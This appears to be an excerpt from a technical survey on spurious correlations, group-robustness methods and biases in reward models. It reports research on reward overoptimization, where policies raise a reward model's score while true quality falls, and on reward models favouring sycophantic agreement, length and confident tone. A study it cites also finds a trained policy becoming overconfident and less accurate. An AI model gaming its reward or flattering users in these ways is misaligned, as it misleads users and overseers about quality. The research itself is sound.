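In *Change is Hard*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) measured the value of group labels more broadly by training over 10,000 models with 20 algorithms on 12 datasets. They compared results when the groups were known throughout, known only in the validation data, and unknown until the final test. The algorithms included learning from failures and Just Train Twice, but not EIIL. Without group labels, methods that normally balance groups can only balance classes, such as blond and non-blond people in CelebA.

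The table gives worst-group accuracy on four of the datasets. The MultiNLI task is to decide whether one sentence contradicts or follows from another.

| Method | Groups known in | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | training and validation | 78.6% | 89.0% | 70.6% | 76.0% |
| Group DRO | validation only | 73.1% | 78.5% | 69.5% | 69.3% |
| Group DRO | neither | 73.1% | 68.3% | 61.5% | 64.1% |
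| Just Train Twice | validation only | 71.0% | 66.0% | 64.3% | 68.4% |
| Just Train Twice | neither | 71.2% | 48.3% | 51.0% | 65.1% |
| ERM | neither | 69.1% | 57.6% | 63.2% | 66.4% |

On these four datasets, Group DRO lost about six points on average when the groups were unknown in training, and about six more when they were also unknown in validation. The first loss is somewhat exaggerated, because for the top row Yang and colleagues selected models by their worst-group accuracy on the test set. Just Train Twice is meant to work without group labels in training, but it lost more than eight points and fell below ERM on three of the four datasets when it didn't have them in validation either.

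Yang and colleagues draw a more optimistic conclusion. When validation groups were unknown, worst-group accuracy fell by less than two points on average across all their datasets, provided they selected models by accuracy on the worst class. Models selected this way averaged 2.4 points below the ideal choice made on the test data, while those selected by overall accuracy averaged 10.2 points below it.

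Without group labels, the average worst-group accuracy over the 12 datasets was 59.9% for ERM, 60.1% for Just Train Twice and 52.9% for learning from failures. Deep feature reweighting did best, at 66.2%. It trains a model with ERM and then retrains the last layer on balanced data. Its whole lead over ERM came from four datasets: Waterbirds, CelebA and two collections of chest X-rays. All four have unequal classes. Yang and colleagues found that the algorithms helped consistently only with unequal classes and spurious correlations. The algorithms made little difference where some attributes were merely rare, and did worse than ERM where attributes in the test data had never appeared in training.

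Reward models can't benefit from this use of classes. In a preference pair, the class is whether the rater chose the first or second response, and the order is arbitrary. Shuffling it makes the classes equal in size, so balancing them would change nothing. A Bradley–Terry model also ranks a pair correctly or incorrectly regardless of the order, so its accuracy on the two classes will be the same apart from chance. Selecting by worst-class accuracy would therefore amount to selecting by overall accuracy, which was one of the worst rules Yang and colleagues tried.

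### Methods from 2025 and 2026

Researchers have since reduced the dependence on group labels, though they disagree about how much. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) observes that all the methods it compares use group information to select the final model, even those designed to work without it. One exception is the method in *Discovering environments with XRM* (2023), which trains two models on different halves of the data and makes each copy the other's confident mistakes. This pushes both models toward shortcuts, and the examples they then get wrong form a separate environment. The method also uses the number of copied mistakes to choose its settings, so no step needs group labels. The paper reports results as good as those with human-made labels.

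*Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (Garg, Aïvodji et al., 2026) proposes a network that branches like a tree. After a first round of training, the network sends the examples it classified correctly to an "easy" branch and the others to a "hard" one, each with its own classifier. Further rounds can split the branches again. On Waterbirds, the hard branch for landbirds received 82% of the landbirds pictured on water. The table compares worst-group accuracies, most of which Garg and colleagues took from earlier papers.

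| Method | Group labels used in | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | training and validation | 90.7% | 89.3% |
| EIIL | validation | 87.3% | 81.3% |
| Just Train Twice | validation | 86.7% | 81.1% |
| ExMap | neither | 92.5% | 84.4% |
| Branching network | neither | 88.0% | 86.1% |
| ERM | neither | 63.3% | 40.3% |

ExMap groups images by which regions most influenced a model's prediction. Without group labels, it and the branching network come close to or surpass Group DRO. These results are much better than those Yang and colleagues obtained without group labels, and they show that the right inductive bias can help almost as much as the labels on these tasks. The figures also depend heavily on tuning and implementation, since EIIL's Waterbirds score is almost nine points higher here than in the original paper.

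Part of the success on Waterbirds may come from the validation images, which show each type of bird equally often on land and on water. Selecting models by ordinary accuracy on such images favors those that ignore the background. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) reports strong worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds without group labels but acknowledges that this balance probably helped. The people who built the validation set could balance it only because they knew the background was the shortcut. CelebA's validation images are not balanced, so this explanation doesn't apply to the 86.1% there.

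Automatic grouping is also less reliable outside the most popular benchmarks. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) tested SpRAy, which, like ExMap, clusters explanations of a model's predictions. SpRAy's group labels were accurate on a simple artificial dataset but considerably less accurate on the others, and correction methods usually worked worse with these labels than with the true ones.

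Garg and colleagues state their assumption precisely, which makes it possible to calculate what happens when it fails. Let ρ be the share of training examples in which the shortcut gives the right label, and let the first model's prediction agree with the shortcut with probability 1 − ε. Among the examples that the model gets wrong, the share in which the shortcut misleads is

(1 − ε)(1 − ρ) / (ερ + (1 − ε)(1 − ρ)).

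With ρ = 0.95 and ε = 0.02, values that model Waterbirds, examples that contradict the shortcut make up 72% of the hard branch, though they are only 5% of the data. If the first model follows the shortcut only 70% of the time (ε = 0.3), their share falls to 11%, and most of the hard branch is ordinary examples. Garg and colleagues say their method will fail if the examples that contradict the shortcut are themselves easy to learn. They have tested it only on images and leave language to future work.

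A developer could instead collect more labels, but active learning, the usual way of choosing which examples to label, has the same difficulty. It has people label the examples about which the current model is least certain. *Active Learning of Robust Models* (Nishikawa-Toomey, Kirsch and colleagues, 2026) shows that a model that has learned a shortcut can be confidently wrong on the examples that would correct it, so active learning seldom selects them. The paper's solution uses recorded metadata in addition to inputs and labels.

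### Would distrusting easy features suit a reward model?

Most of these methods assume that the feature a model learns first is spurious. For reward models, this is plausible in some important cases. Length and a confident tone are much easier to detect than a subtle error in a proof, so a first model would probably rely on them. Its mistakes would then include many pairs where the shorter or more hesitant response was better.

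A method like EIIL might even remove a rater bias that true invariance learning would keep. In the invented comparisons of correct and confident responses, confidence predicts the rater's choice better than correctness does, so EIIL's reference model would probably rely on confidence. The final model would then reward correctness instead, whichever of the two accounts was true. The developer wants correctness in both cases, so EIIL's failure to track what is really invariant would be an advantage here.

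But the result would depend on the raters being careless. If they chose the correct response 90% of the time and the confident one 85%, and correctness were easy enough for the reference model to learn, the same procedure would treat correctness as the shortcut. Many easy features should also be rewarded. For example, raters rightly prefer an answer in the language of the question, and a reward model can learn this almost immediately. A method that discounts easy features may train the model to give less weight to whether the languages match.

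Noisy labels are also a problem for methods that learn from a first model's mistakes. Because raters often disagree, many of a good first model's apparent mistakes would be on pairs that another rater would have labeled the other way. Just Train Twice would give these pairs extra weight, so the second model would learn more from the least reliable labels in the dataset.

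## What reward models pick up from preference data

Discounting the features a reward model learns most easily makes sense only if most of them are shortcuts. Verhoeven and colleagues studied what ordinary training picks up without correction. They used two public datasets in which people chatted with language models and marked the responses they liked. PRISM has 57,900 preference pairs from about 1,400 people, and the responses to each person's opening message came from a pool of 21 language models. COMMUNITY has 137,000 pairs from about 770 people, and a single model wrote every response.

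### Which choices a reward model has to memorize

For each dataset, Verhoeven and colleagues trained 25 reward models, leaving out a different fifth of the users each time. Every pair was therefore in the training data of 20 reward models and missing from that of the other five. Let p be the probability that a reward model gives to the choice the person actually made. The counterfactual memorization of a pair is

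(average p among the 20 models that trained on the pair) − (average p among the five that did not).

If the averages are 0.9 and 0.4, memorization is 0.5, and the models get this pair right only because it was in their training data. If they are 0.9 and 0.85, other people's choices were enough to predict this one. The second average is more useful for finding shortcuts because it reflects the rules a reward model applies to new responses.

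To see which pairs need memorizing, Verhoeven and colleagues annotated every response with 84 features, such as length, emotion, politeness, refusal and flattery. They then trained a small network to predict the averages from these features and from what the datasets record about the users and conversations. In PRISM, the features explained 56% of the variance in the first average, 52% in the second and 39% in the difference. In COMMUNITY, the figures were 63%, 38% and 33%. The features therefore don't explain about half the variation on unseen PRISM pairs, and they leave more unexplained in COMMUNITY. Some of this variation is surely noise, since five models give only a rough average, but some could come from features that aren't on the list.

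In PRISM, the most important information was which language model had written each response. The reward models weren't given this, so they must have inferred it from style. Their ranking of the 21 language models closely matched the users' own (rank correlation 0.81 to 0.85). This shortcut works well on average because better models do write better answers, but it fails when a usually weak model writes the better response. The reward models predicted such choices badly unless they had trained on them. The invented example of two models that differ in their use of semicolons works the same way. A policy could likewise copy a strong model's style without its accuracy.

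This shortcut can't exist in COMMUNITY, where all the responses have the same author. In that dataset, the reward models did badly on the less educated users from the second recruitment wave. Users with at most a secondary education make up 14% of all users and nearly all of the second wave, so the data can't separate an effect of schooling from an effect of recruitment. A developer listing possible shortcuts would think of length and flattery, and perhaps education, but would be unlikely to think of the recruitment wave. It was noticed only because the dataset records it. The result doesn't prove that the scores depend on some trace of the second wave. These users may want different things, in which case the reward models had learned the first wave's preferences and applied them to everyone.

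The reward models also relied on simple rules. On unseen pairs, they tended to score longer, more complex and more compliant responses higher, and they had to memorize the exceptions. In PRISM, the exceptions included refusals that users preferred and winning answers as short as one word. Flattery mattered little overall, but predictions on unseen pairs were markedly worse when only the chosen response accepted the user's framing without question, so the reward models gave this habit less weight than the users did.

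These reward models memorized pairs where users had a strong preference. An ideal reward model would do the reverse, memorizing close calls and handling obvious ones by general rules. In PRISM this is partly by design, because the training loss required a larger gap in scores when the user's ratings were further apart. But the pattern was the same for COMMUNITY, where the loss had no such term.

The study probably overstates memorization, because Verhoeven and colleagues trained for three passes through the data even though accuracy on unseen pairs was best after one (65% against 63% in PRISM, and 72% against 69% in COMMUNITY). The reward models had only a billion parameters, but a shorter run with three billion gave much the same ranking of features.

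### Biases in released reward models

Larger reward models with carefully chosen data have similar problems. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five downloadable reward models. Four are recent and score well on RewardBench 2, a standard benchmark, and the fifth, based on DeBERTa, dates from 2023. The table shows how they handled length, hedging and agreement with the user.

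| Reward model | Short correct answer beats a wrong one | Long correct answer beats a wrong one | Accuracy lost when the correct answer is hedged | Agreement with a user's wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | 9.4 points | 63% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 30.6 points | 43% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 23.1 points | 24% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 22.6 points | 58% |
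| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 27.1 points | 31% |

The first two columns come from school mathematics problems. Short correct answers averaged 171 words, wrong answers 184, and long correct answers 477. DeBERTa couldn't distinguish correct answers from wrong ones of similar length, but it usually scored the long answer higher. The newer models have the opposite bias, apparently because their developers overcorrected when they curated the training data to remove the preference for length.

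For the hedging test, Fein and colleagues put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of the correct answer. A lower score for the hedged answer probably reflects a rater bias, since people tend to like confident answers. The last column covers only questions the reward model answered correctly when the user made no suggestion, so lack of knowledge doesn't explain its agreement with the user's suggestion.

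Fein and colleagues also found two previously undocumented biases in reward models. One was that when a prompt listed four options, accuracy depended on the position of the correct one. On mathematics questions, the standard deviation of accuracy across the four positions was 28 points for DeBERTa and 8 to 17 points for the other models. DeBERTa favored the last option, while the newer models tended to favor the first over the last.

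The other new bias is for or against the style of particular language models. For 4,800 responses, Fein and colleagues measured how much more probable each response was under one language model than under nine others, and correlated this with the reward. The correlations averaged only about 0.1 in absolute value, but each reward model had some between 0.2 and 0.4. This resembles the reliance on the writer's identity in PRISM, but it appears in reward models that developers use.

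### What a simple edit can remove

Fein and colleagues tried to remove the biases without retraining. A reward model computes its score from a list of internal activations, h. For each bias, they collected examples that differ in the unwanted feature, such as long and short correct answers to the same question. They averaged the activations for each kind, took the difference and scaled it to length one. This gives a direction p, and the edit removes whatever part of h lies along it:

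h′ = h − (p · h) p.

The final layer then computes the score from h′.

The edit worked well for hedging, which had lowered accuracy by 9 to 31 points. Afterward the loss was less than two points, and for two of the models hedging helped slightly. On long correct answers, AllenAI-Llama-8B's accuracy rose from 56.2% to 75.5%, but Skywork-Llama-8B's rose only from 67.7% to 69.8%. DeBERTa's fell from 83.7% to 46.6%, about chance, because its earlier accuracy had come from the length bias. Results for position were mixed. The edit cut DeBERTa's variation on mathematics questions from 28 points to four but left Skywork-Llama-8B's unchanged. Removing several biases at once lowered average accuracy on RewardBench 2 only from 70.1% to 69.3%.

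The edit worked less well on agreement with the user. On one set of questions, it reduced Skywork-Qwen-8B's agreement with wrong suggestions from 36.5% to 16.0%. But it also reduced how often a correct suggestion helped on questions the model got wrong unaided, from 57.0% to 16.8%. The direction for agreement apparently also contains useful information about the answer. Fein and colleagues expect a single direction to fail for model style too, because style is entangled with content and varies with the prompt.

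The edit requires somebody to name the bias first, as the corrections for length do. A developer who had edited out the length and hedging biases in 2025 would have unknowingly left the position bias in place.

### Why choosing the highest score is a harsher test

Policy training favors whichever responses score highest, unlike a natural shift in the data, such as a move to a new hospital. The simplest version of this selection is best-of-n sampling, in which a policy generates n responses to a prompt and the developer keeps the highest-scoring one.

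Suppose the score of a response is

S = Q + bT,

where Q is its quality and T is a spurious trait, such as an assured tone. Across responses, Q and T are independent and follow the standard normal distribution. The score then has variance 1 + b². Given a score of S, the expected quality is S/(1 + b²), and the trait's expected contribution to the score is b²S/(1 + b²). Let m be the average maximum of n standard normal draws. The highest of n scores averages m√(1 + b²), so the chosen response has, on average,

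quality m/√(1 + b²) and trait level bm/√(1 + b²).

With b = 0.5 and n = 100, m is about 2.5. The winning score averages 2.80, of which 2.24 comes from quality and 0.56 from the trait. This 80/20 split holds for any n. Choosing by quality alone would have given an average quality of 2.5, so rewarding a harmless trait loses about a tenth of the possible gain.

If the trait lowers true value, the loss can be much larger. When the true value is Q − cT, the average gain is m(1 − bc)/√(1 + b²). At c = 1 this is 1.12, half the gain with a harmless trait, and at c = 2 it is zero. At c = 3 the chosen response is on average 1.12 worse than a random one, and sampling more responses makes it even worse. But an ordinary test would catch the c = 3 case, because the score would pick the better of two random responses less than half the time.

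Harm that appears only at the extremes is harder to detect. Let the true value be Q + 1 − T², so that a moderate amount of the trait does little harm and a large amount does a lot. Adding 1 makes the average value of a random response zero. On random pairs, the score still ranks the more valuable response higher about 75% of the time, slightly more often than InstructGPT's contractors agreed with one another. The table shows the effect of selection.

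| Responses sampled | Score of the chosen one | Its quality | Its trait level | Its true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.72 | 1.38 | 0.69 | 1.03 |
| 100 | 2.80 | 2.24 | 1.12 | 1.15 |
| 1,000 | 3.62 | 2.90 | 1.45 | 0.97 |
| 10,000 | 4.31 | 3.44 | 1.72 | 0.66 |

The score keeps rising, but true value peaks at around 50 responses and then falls. This drop occurs at trait levels that few training pairs contain, so collecting more pairs from the same source would reveal it only slowly.

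Reinforcement learning has the same effect. The policy that maximizes the RLHF objective with drift penalty β gives each response a probability proportional to π₀(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β). If a response starts with a probability of 2% and its reward is 4β above all the others, its odds grow by a factor of e⁴, or about 55, and its probability rises to 53%. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a similar example with three responses. The reward ranks the two common ones correctly but is highest for the third, which is the worst and has a probability of 2%. A test on typical outputs would rarely include that response.

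Reward models can also misrank responses that differ only slightly from ordinary ones. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) describes a search in which GPT-4o rewrites the words that most affect a reward model's score, without changing the meaning, until the ranking of two responses flips.

### Overoptimization in experiments

Researchers use the term overoptimization for cases where further optimization raises the score but lowers true value. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the standard early measurements in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Because human judgments were too expensive, they used a reward model with six billion parameters in place of people and called its score the gold reward. They trained smaller reward models on 90,000 comparisons that the larger model had labelled, then optimized against the smaller ones and tracked the gold reward.

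Their measure of optimization is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the new policy and the original one, which is the average of the log ratio that the RLHF objective penalizes. For best-of-n it equals log n − (n − 1)/n, or 3.6 for n = 100. With d for its square root, the gold reward followed

d(α − γd) for best-of-n and d(α − γ log d) for reinforcement learning,

where α and γ are constants that they fitted separately for each method. They chose the first formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000. The invented example behaves in nearly the same way. True value there is roughly 0.89m − 0.2m², and m grows roughly in proportion to d.

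Gao and colleagues point out that independent, normally distributed noise in the score could slow the growth of gold reward but never reverse it. The fall in gold reward must therefore have another cause, such as a trait that does harm at the extremes. Larger reward models and more data gave higher gold scores. Adding a KL penalty had about the same effect as stopping early and did not increase gold reward at a given distance from the original policy.

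A later result concerns the amount of data. According to Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, the achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(log M, K),

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the allowed KL divergence. Drifting further from the original policy helps only until K reaches about log M, after which the data can't tell the developer which responses are better. They tested the dependence on M with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, smaller reward models trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, and up to 8,192 responses per prompt. With noiseless labels, the formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the peak gain, though for the smallest reward model a plain logarithm fitted almost as well. If the gain were exactly proportional to √log M, going from a thousand comparisons to a million would raise it by only 41%.

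Aouad and colleagues' theory treats the quality of each response as an independent random draw, so it contains no shared features and no shortcuts. Its limit comes from scarce data alone, and a shortcut would make it worse. In both experiments, the gold model defines what counts as good. If people reward flattery and the gold model has learned to do the same, flattery counts as quality. These curves therefore can't show the damage from rater biases.

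True quality doesn't always fall as the reward model's score rises. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026), between 41% and 66% of the final gain in score had no counterpart in gold reward, yet gold reward levelled off rather than collapsing. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) explains that the shape of the curve depends on how the reward model's errors relate to the behavior that optimization favors. For example, if a reward model overrates every response by the same amount, selection does no harm.

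The problem also occurs without a reward model trained on preferences. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes a policy trained on a checklist of criteria for medical answers. On a different medical benchmark, the gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and averaged 28.2% over steps 400 to 600, while the training score kept climbing to 72%. In the science experiment, the gold score fell by 22 points from its peak. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found a similar curve for methods that train a policy directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model. Smaller policies relied more on length, and correcting for length did not prevent overoptimization.

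### Removing one bias can strengthen another

After a developer corrects a reward model's score for one spurious trait, optimization can still favor the others. Suppose the score contains two independent spurious traits, each with a weight of 0.5. The highest-scoring of 100 responses then has an average quality of 2.05 and an average level of 1.02 on each trait. If the developer removes the first trait from the score, quality rises to 2.24, but the level of the second trait also rises, to 1.12. The correction is worthwhile if the second trait is harmless, but may not be if that trait does serious damage at high levels. The effect can be larger when the traits are correlated.

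*Reward Bias Substitution* shows this in actual policy training. A three-billion-parameter model was trained against one of the Skywork reward models, with a length penalty subtracted from the reward. As the penalty increased, the average response shrank from 204 to 170 tokens, as intended. But the policy's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and its accuracy on open-ended factual questions fell from 56% to 41%. Training without the penalty left both at their original levels, so the penalty was responsible. A plausible reason is that hedges add length and the reward model gives higher scores to answers without them.

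The paper also proves that tests on a fixed set of responses can't rule this out. It constructs four starting policies for which every such test gives identical results, even a test that uses the true reward. With the first policy the correction succeeds, with the second it succeeds but strengthens a different bias, with the third it only shifts the bias, and with the fourth it overcorrects and lowers true reward. The outcomes differ because each policy, once trained, produces different responses that aren't in the test set. When the same researchers applied Fein and colleagues' edit to best-of-n selection, it improved results on four of the five reward models.

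They recommend testing a corrected reward model on responses from a policy optimized against it, and measuring true quality along with at least length, confidence and flattery. Such a test can show that the correction didn't strengthen any of the measured biases. If an unmeasured bias grows instead, it can show up only as a loss of true quality, and only if the people or tools that judge quality don't share the bias.

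## Side information that could replace environment labels

A developer who can't list every bias may still have records that help expose one, like the recruitment waves in COMMUNITY. Such records are side information, meaning variables like time or source that accompany each example but are neither input nor label. Lin and colleagues proved that inputs and labels alone can't identify the invariant features, and worked out what kind of side information would be enough. Their method, ZIN, uses this information to divide the data into environments without anyone having to name a spurious feature.

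### How ZIN finds a split

ZIN learns a function ρ that turns the side information Z into K shares, one for each environment, that add up to 1. With K = 2, an example from week 1 might belong 90% to one environment and 10% to the other, and it counts toward each environment's loss in those proportions. The developer chooses K, but the choice made little difference in the experiments.

ZIN then compares a classifier w that all the environments share with a separate classifier wₖ for each environment. All of them use the same features Φ. The objective is to

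minimize over Φ and w, and maximize over ρ and w₁, …, w_K:  R(w, Φ) + λ Σₖ [Rₖ(w, Φ) − Rₖ(wₖ, Φ)],

where R is the ordinary average loss, Rₖ is the loss in environment k, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. Each bracket measures how much environment k would gain from having its own classifier. If the features relate to the label in the same way everywhere, it gains nothing. Maximizing over ρ finds the split that makes the current features look least stable, and minimizing over Φ discards the features that this split exposes.

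In the invented preference table, the longer response won every comparison in week 1 and half of them in week 4. A reward model that uses only length has an average loss of 0.56 with one length bonus for both weeks. With a separate bonus for each week, the loss approaches zero in week 1 and is 0.69 in week 4, for an average of 0.35. Splitting the data by week therefore gives length a penalty of about 0.2λ. Accuracy has no penalty, because separate bonuses for it would not lower the loss. A split unrelated to the week would not penalize length either, but ZIN searches for the split with the largest penalty.

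Solving this problem exactly is impractical for neural networks, so Lin and colleagues approximate it in two stages. They train an ordinary model while searching for the ρ that maximizes IRM's squared-derivative penalty, then fix ρ and train with that penalty. The procedure resembles EIIL's, except that ZIN must treat examples with the same Z alike.

### What the side information has to satisfy

H(Y | A) is the lowest average loss any classifier can achieve when predicting the label Y from A. ZIN needs two conditions.

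1. Preservation: H(Y | Xᵥ, ρ(Z)) = H(Y | Xᵥ) for every split ρ. To someone who already knows the invariant features Xᵥ, the side information adds nothing about the label.
2. Variation: for every spurious feature Xₛ there is a split ρ with H(Y | Xₛ) − H(Y | Xₛ, ρ(Z)) ≥ C, where C is a positive constant. Some split has to change the feature's relation to the label.

If both hold, ZIN selects exactly the invariant features for a suitable λ. The proof also assumes that every feature adds information of its own, and that adding a second feature never completely hides the instability of a spurious one. The proof covers selection from a list of features. Lin and colleagues extend it to linear mixtures but give no guarantee for features that a neural network learns.

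They also prove that ZIN needs both conditions. Suppose Z violates preservation because it includes a note that the rater wrote after choosing. ZIN could then put most wins for the first response in one environment and most wins for the second in the other. Even a feature like accuracy would look unstable, and ZIN would discard it. A spurious feature that violates variation incurs no penalty under any split, and using it lowers the loss, so ZIN keeps it.

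A simulation shows both failures. Each example has a location with two coordinates, and the strength of the spurious feature changes along only one of them. Lin and colleagues gave ZIN different variables as Z and measured accuracy in four test environments.

| Variable used as Z | Preservation | Variation | Average accuracy | Worst accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both coordinates | holds | holds | 78.8% | 77.3% |
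| The coordinate that matters | holds | holds | 78.8% | 77.2% |
| The other coordinate | holds | fails | 56.3% | 16.8% |
| The input features | fails | holds | 59.9% | 26.0% |
| The input features and the label | fails | holds | 71.1% | 58.9% |

With the wrong coordinate, ZIN did no better than ERM, which scored 56.2% on average and 16.6% at worst. With both coordinates, ZIN averaged 78.8% against IRM's 73.2%, even though only IRM had the true division into four blocks. The blocks formed two pairs of duplicates, which ZIN merged.

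### Results on photographs and satellite data

On the CelebA task where gender is a shortcut for predicting smiling, ERM scored 47.6% in the worst test environment, and IRM scored 75.0% with environments based on the true gender labels. ZIN had no gender labels, but it could use other recorded attributes, such as youth, blond hair and eyeglasses. It scored 47.6% with one attribute, 63.5% with four and 67.3% with seven. With seven attributes, it recovered about 70% of IRM's advantage over ERM.

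This is encouraging, but the researchers who picked the seven attributes knew that gender was the shortcut. Two of the seven, blond hair and a big nose, are probably not equally common among the men and women in these photographs, so together the attributes may partly reveal gender. Another, high cheekbones, may violate preservation because smiling raises the cheeks.

The table adds ZIN to the earlier land-cover results.

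| Method | Accuracy on familiar continents | Accuracy in Africa |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 75.9% | 58.3% |
| ERM with climate as an extra input | 76.6% | 54.8% |
| EIIL, without side information | 72.6% | 64.8% |
| ZIN, splitting by climate | 72.6% | 62.5% |
| ZIN, splitting by location | 72.2% | 66.1% |

Climate data lowered accuracy in Africa when ERM used it as an input, but raised accuracy when ZIN used it only to split the data. Lin and colleagues think climate did worse than location because climate helps predict land cover directly, which violates preservation. This can't be the whole explanation, since latitude and longitude largely determine climate. ZIN beat EIIL by only 1.3 points.

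ZIN's average squared error in predicting house prices was 0.33 with the year of construction as Z, compared with 0.48 for ERM and 0.45 for IRM with environments made by hand from ten-year periods. EIIL did not improve when it was also given the year of construction.

### Which records in preference data would qualify?

This analysis is based on how developers collect preference data, not on experiments. The label is whether the rater chose the first response, and the invariant features are whatever in the two responses sways raters, including their biases. Preservation then means that, for a given pair of responses, the rater's choice must not depend on Z.

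Preservation is generally hard to check because nobody knows the invariant features in advance. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Provably Invariant Learning without Domain Information*, suggest splitting on input attributes that are statistically independent of the label. Such an attribute can't be an effect of the label, since effects are normally correlated with their causes. Once all the label's direct causes are known, only its effects carry further information about it, so the attribute carries none. The argument relies on faithfulness, the assumption that no causal influence is hidden by cancelling out.

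Preference pairs violate faithfulness by design. Developers shuffle the order of the responses, so the first one wins half the time for every rater, date and prompt. These three variables are therefore independent of the label, even though a rater's identity influences the choice. All three would pass Tan and colleagues' test.

A better check would be to show raters the same pairs again under different conditions. A repeated pair has exactly the same features, including those nobody has named, so if raters choose differently in week 1 and week 4, the date violates preservation.

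Rater identity would probably fail this check, because some people want detail and others want brevity. The disagreement among Zhu and colleagues' sentiment annotators suggests how large such differences can be. Raters also differ in care. Suppose half of them choose the correct response 90% of the time, and the other half, who are in a hurry, do so only 60% of the time. A reward model that uses only correctness has a loss of 0.56 if the bonus for a correct response is the same for all raters, and 0.50 if each group has its own bonus. ZIN would therefore penalize correctness by 0.06λ, although both groups favor it. Using correctness lowers the loss by 0.13 compared with guessing, so ZIN would discard it if λ were above about 2.

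Randomly assigning pairs to raters creates another problem, because any accidental link between semicolons and quality is then equally strong in every rater's pairs. The remaining differences come from the raters themselves and are no reason to distrust semicolons more than correctness.

Collection date is more promising. If a developer replaces the policy that writes the responses but keeps the same raters and instructions, accidental correlations can change while the standard of judgment stays the same. In practice, the standard can change too, because raters leave, receive new instructions or get faster with experience. A developer could detect this by including a few hundred repeated pairs in each batch, then treat the periods before and after a change in the standard separately. Even then, the date can expose only features whose relation to the choices changed during collection.

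The source of a prompt often indicates what the rater was looking for. In Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, raters judged one set of prompts for helpfulness and a rather different set for harmlessness. The same pair could get opposite choices under the two objectives, so the source violates preservation. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar used a version of this dataset in which artificial labels filled in the missing judgments, and varied how often the objective matched the type of prompt. They gave the objective to three kinds of reward model. When the objective had always matched the prompt type in training, all three scored below 55% on mismatched pairs. Mixing prompts and objectives helped all of them. A model trained to keep its internal features from revealing the objective did best, especially when the objective usually matched the prompt type. Assigning prompts to raters at random would prevent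 the problem.

Prompt source can be useful when the same standard applies to every source. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) introduces DIAL, which trains a reward model on preferences from one source and unlabeled examples from another. In a small synthetic test, the model had to pick the odd one out of five foods. If the other four are always fruits in training, the rule "choose whatever isn't a fruit" works perfectly, but it fails on sets of four vegetables and a fruit. Models trained the ordinary way on one category often did no better than random guessing (20%) on the others. DIAL learned the right rule without any labels from the new category.

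The identity of the model that wrote each response is probably the strongest candidate. If raters can't see it, it can influence them only through the text, so preservation holds. In the earlier invented example, a stronger model used more semicolons, and neither date nor rater identity could expose the shortcut. Recording which model wrote each response could expose it, because semicolons point to the better response only when the two responses come from different models.

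The record should leave out which model wrote the first response. Otherwise, ZIN could group all the pairs in which the stronger model came first, which is close to sorting by label. A more serious problem is that a reward model detects only some of what makes a response good. A feature it does detect, such as correct arithmetic, is also evidence that the stronger model wrote the response, and so that the response is better in ways the reward model can't detect. Correct arithmetic would then predict choices better in mixed pairs than in pairs written by one model, and ZIN would penalize it along with the semicolons.

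Side information cannot help with a spurious feature whose relation to the choices is constant across all the data, because these methods need that relation to differ between environments. For example, if one model writes every response and always adds headings when its confidence in the answer is high, headings may predict the choice equally well for every date, source and rater.

A strong correlation between two features can make a reward model less accurate even when both features deserve reward. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar trained reward models on artificial choices that depended on truthfulness and on following instructions. When the two features had a correlation of 0.6 in training, accuracy was 67.8% on pairs with a similar correlation and 59.7% on pairs where the correlation was negative. When the features were uncorrelated in training, accuracy was 69.3% and 64.5%, respectively.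 The correlation is 0.63 in the full dataset from which they drew these pairs.

### Recovering the wanted features behind a text

Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*, apply similar ideas directly to reward models. They assume that hidden variables generate each prompt and response:

text = g(c, s),

where c stands for the wanted variables, s for the spurious ones, and g is a function that can be inverted, so that the text determines both. They first suppose that the developer has a surrogate u, a recorded measure of the unwanted attribute, such as length or the mention of a certain concept. The spurious variables depend on u and the wanted ones are independent of it.

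A model can provably recover the non-spurious variables c, up to an invertible transformation, if the distribution of the spurious variables s varies enough with the side information u. Any event that depends on s must differ in probability between at least two values of u. This result can hold with only two values of u, whereas an earlier theorem required 2m + 1 values for m spurious variables. A reward model that takes only c as input can't reward anything that depends on u.

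This definition can treat useful features as spurious. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar point out that complete responses are rarely short. If u is length, completeness depends on u and so counts as spurious, even though raters have good reason to value it.

To apply the theory, Ng and colleagues trained a network that compresses each text into c and s and then reconstructs the text, with a penalty if c and u are related. They then trained a small reward model on c. In one experiment, they inserted the phrase "Yes, you are right" so that it usually accompanied correct answers in the training data, and they weakened or reversed this link in the test data. In another, the training data consisted of positive shoe reviews that mentioned color and negative ones that mentioned size. The table gives the lowest accuracy across the test sets.

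| Reward model | Agreement phrase | Shoe reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 47% | 31% |
| Ordinary, with an invariance penalty | 54% | 34% |
| Trained on c only | 63% | 60% |
| Random scores | 49% | 49% |

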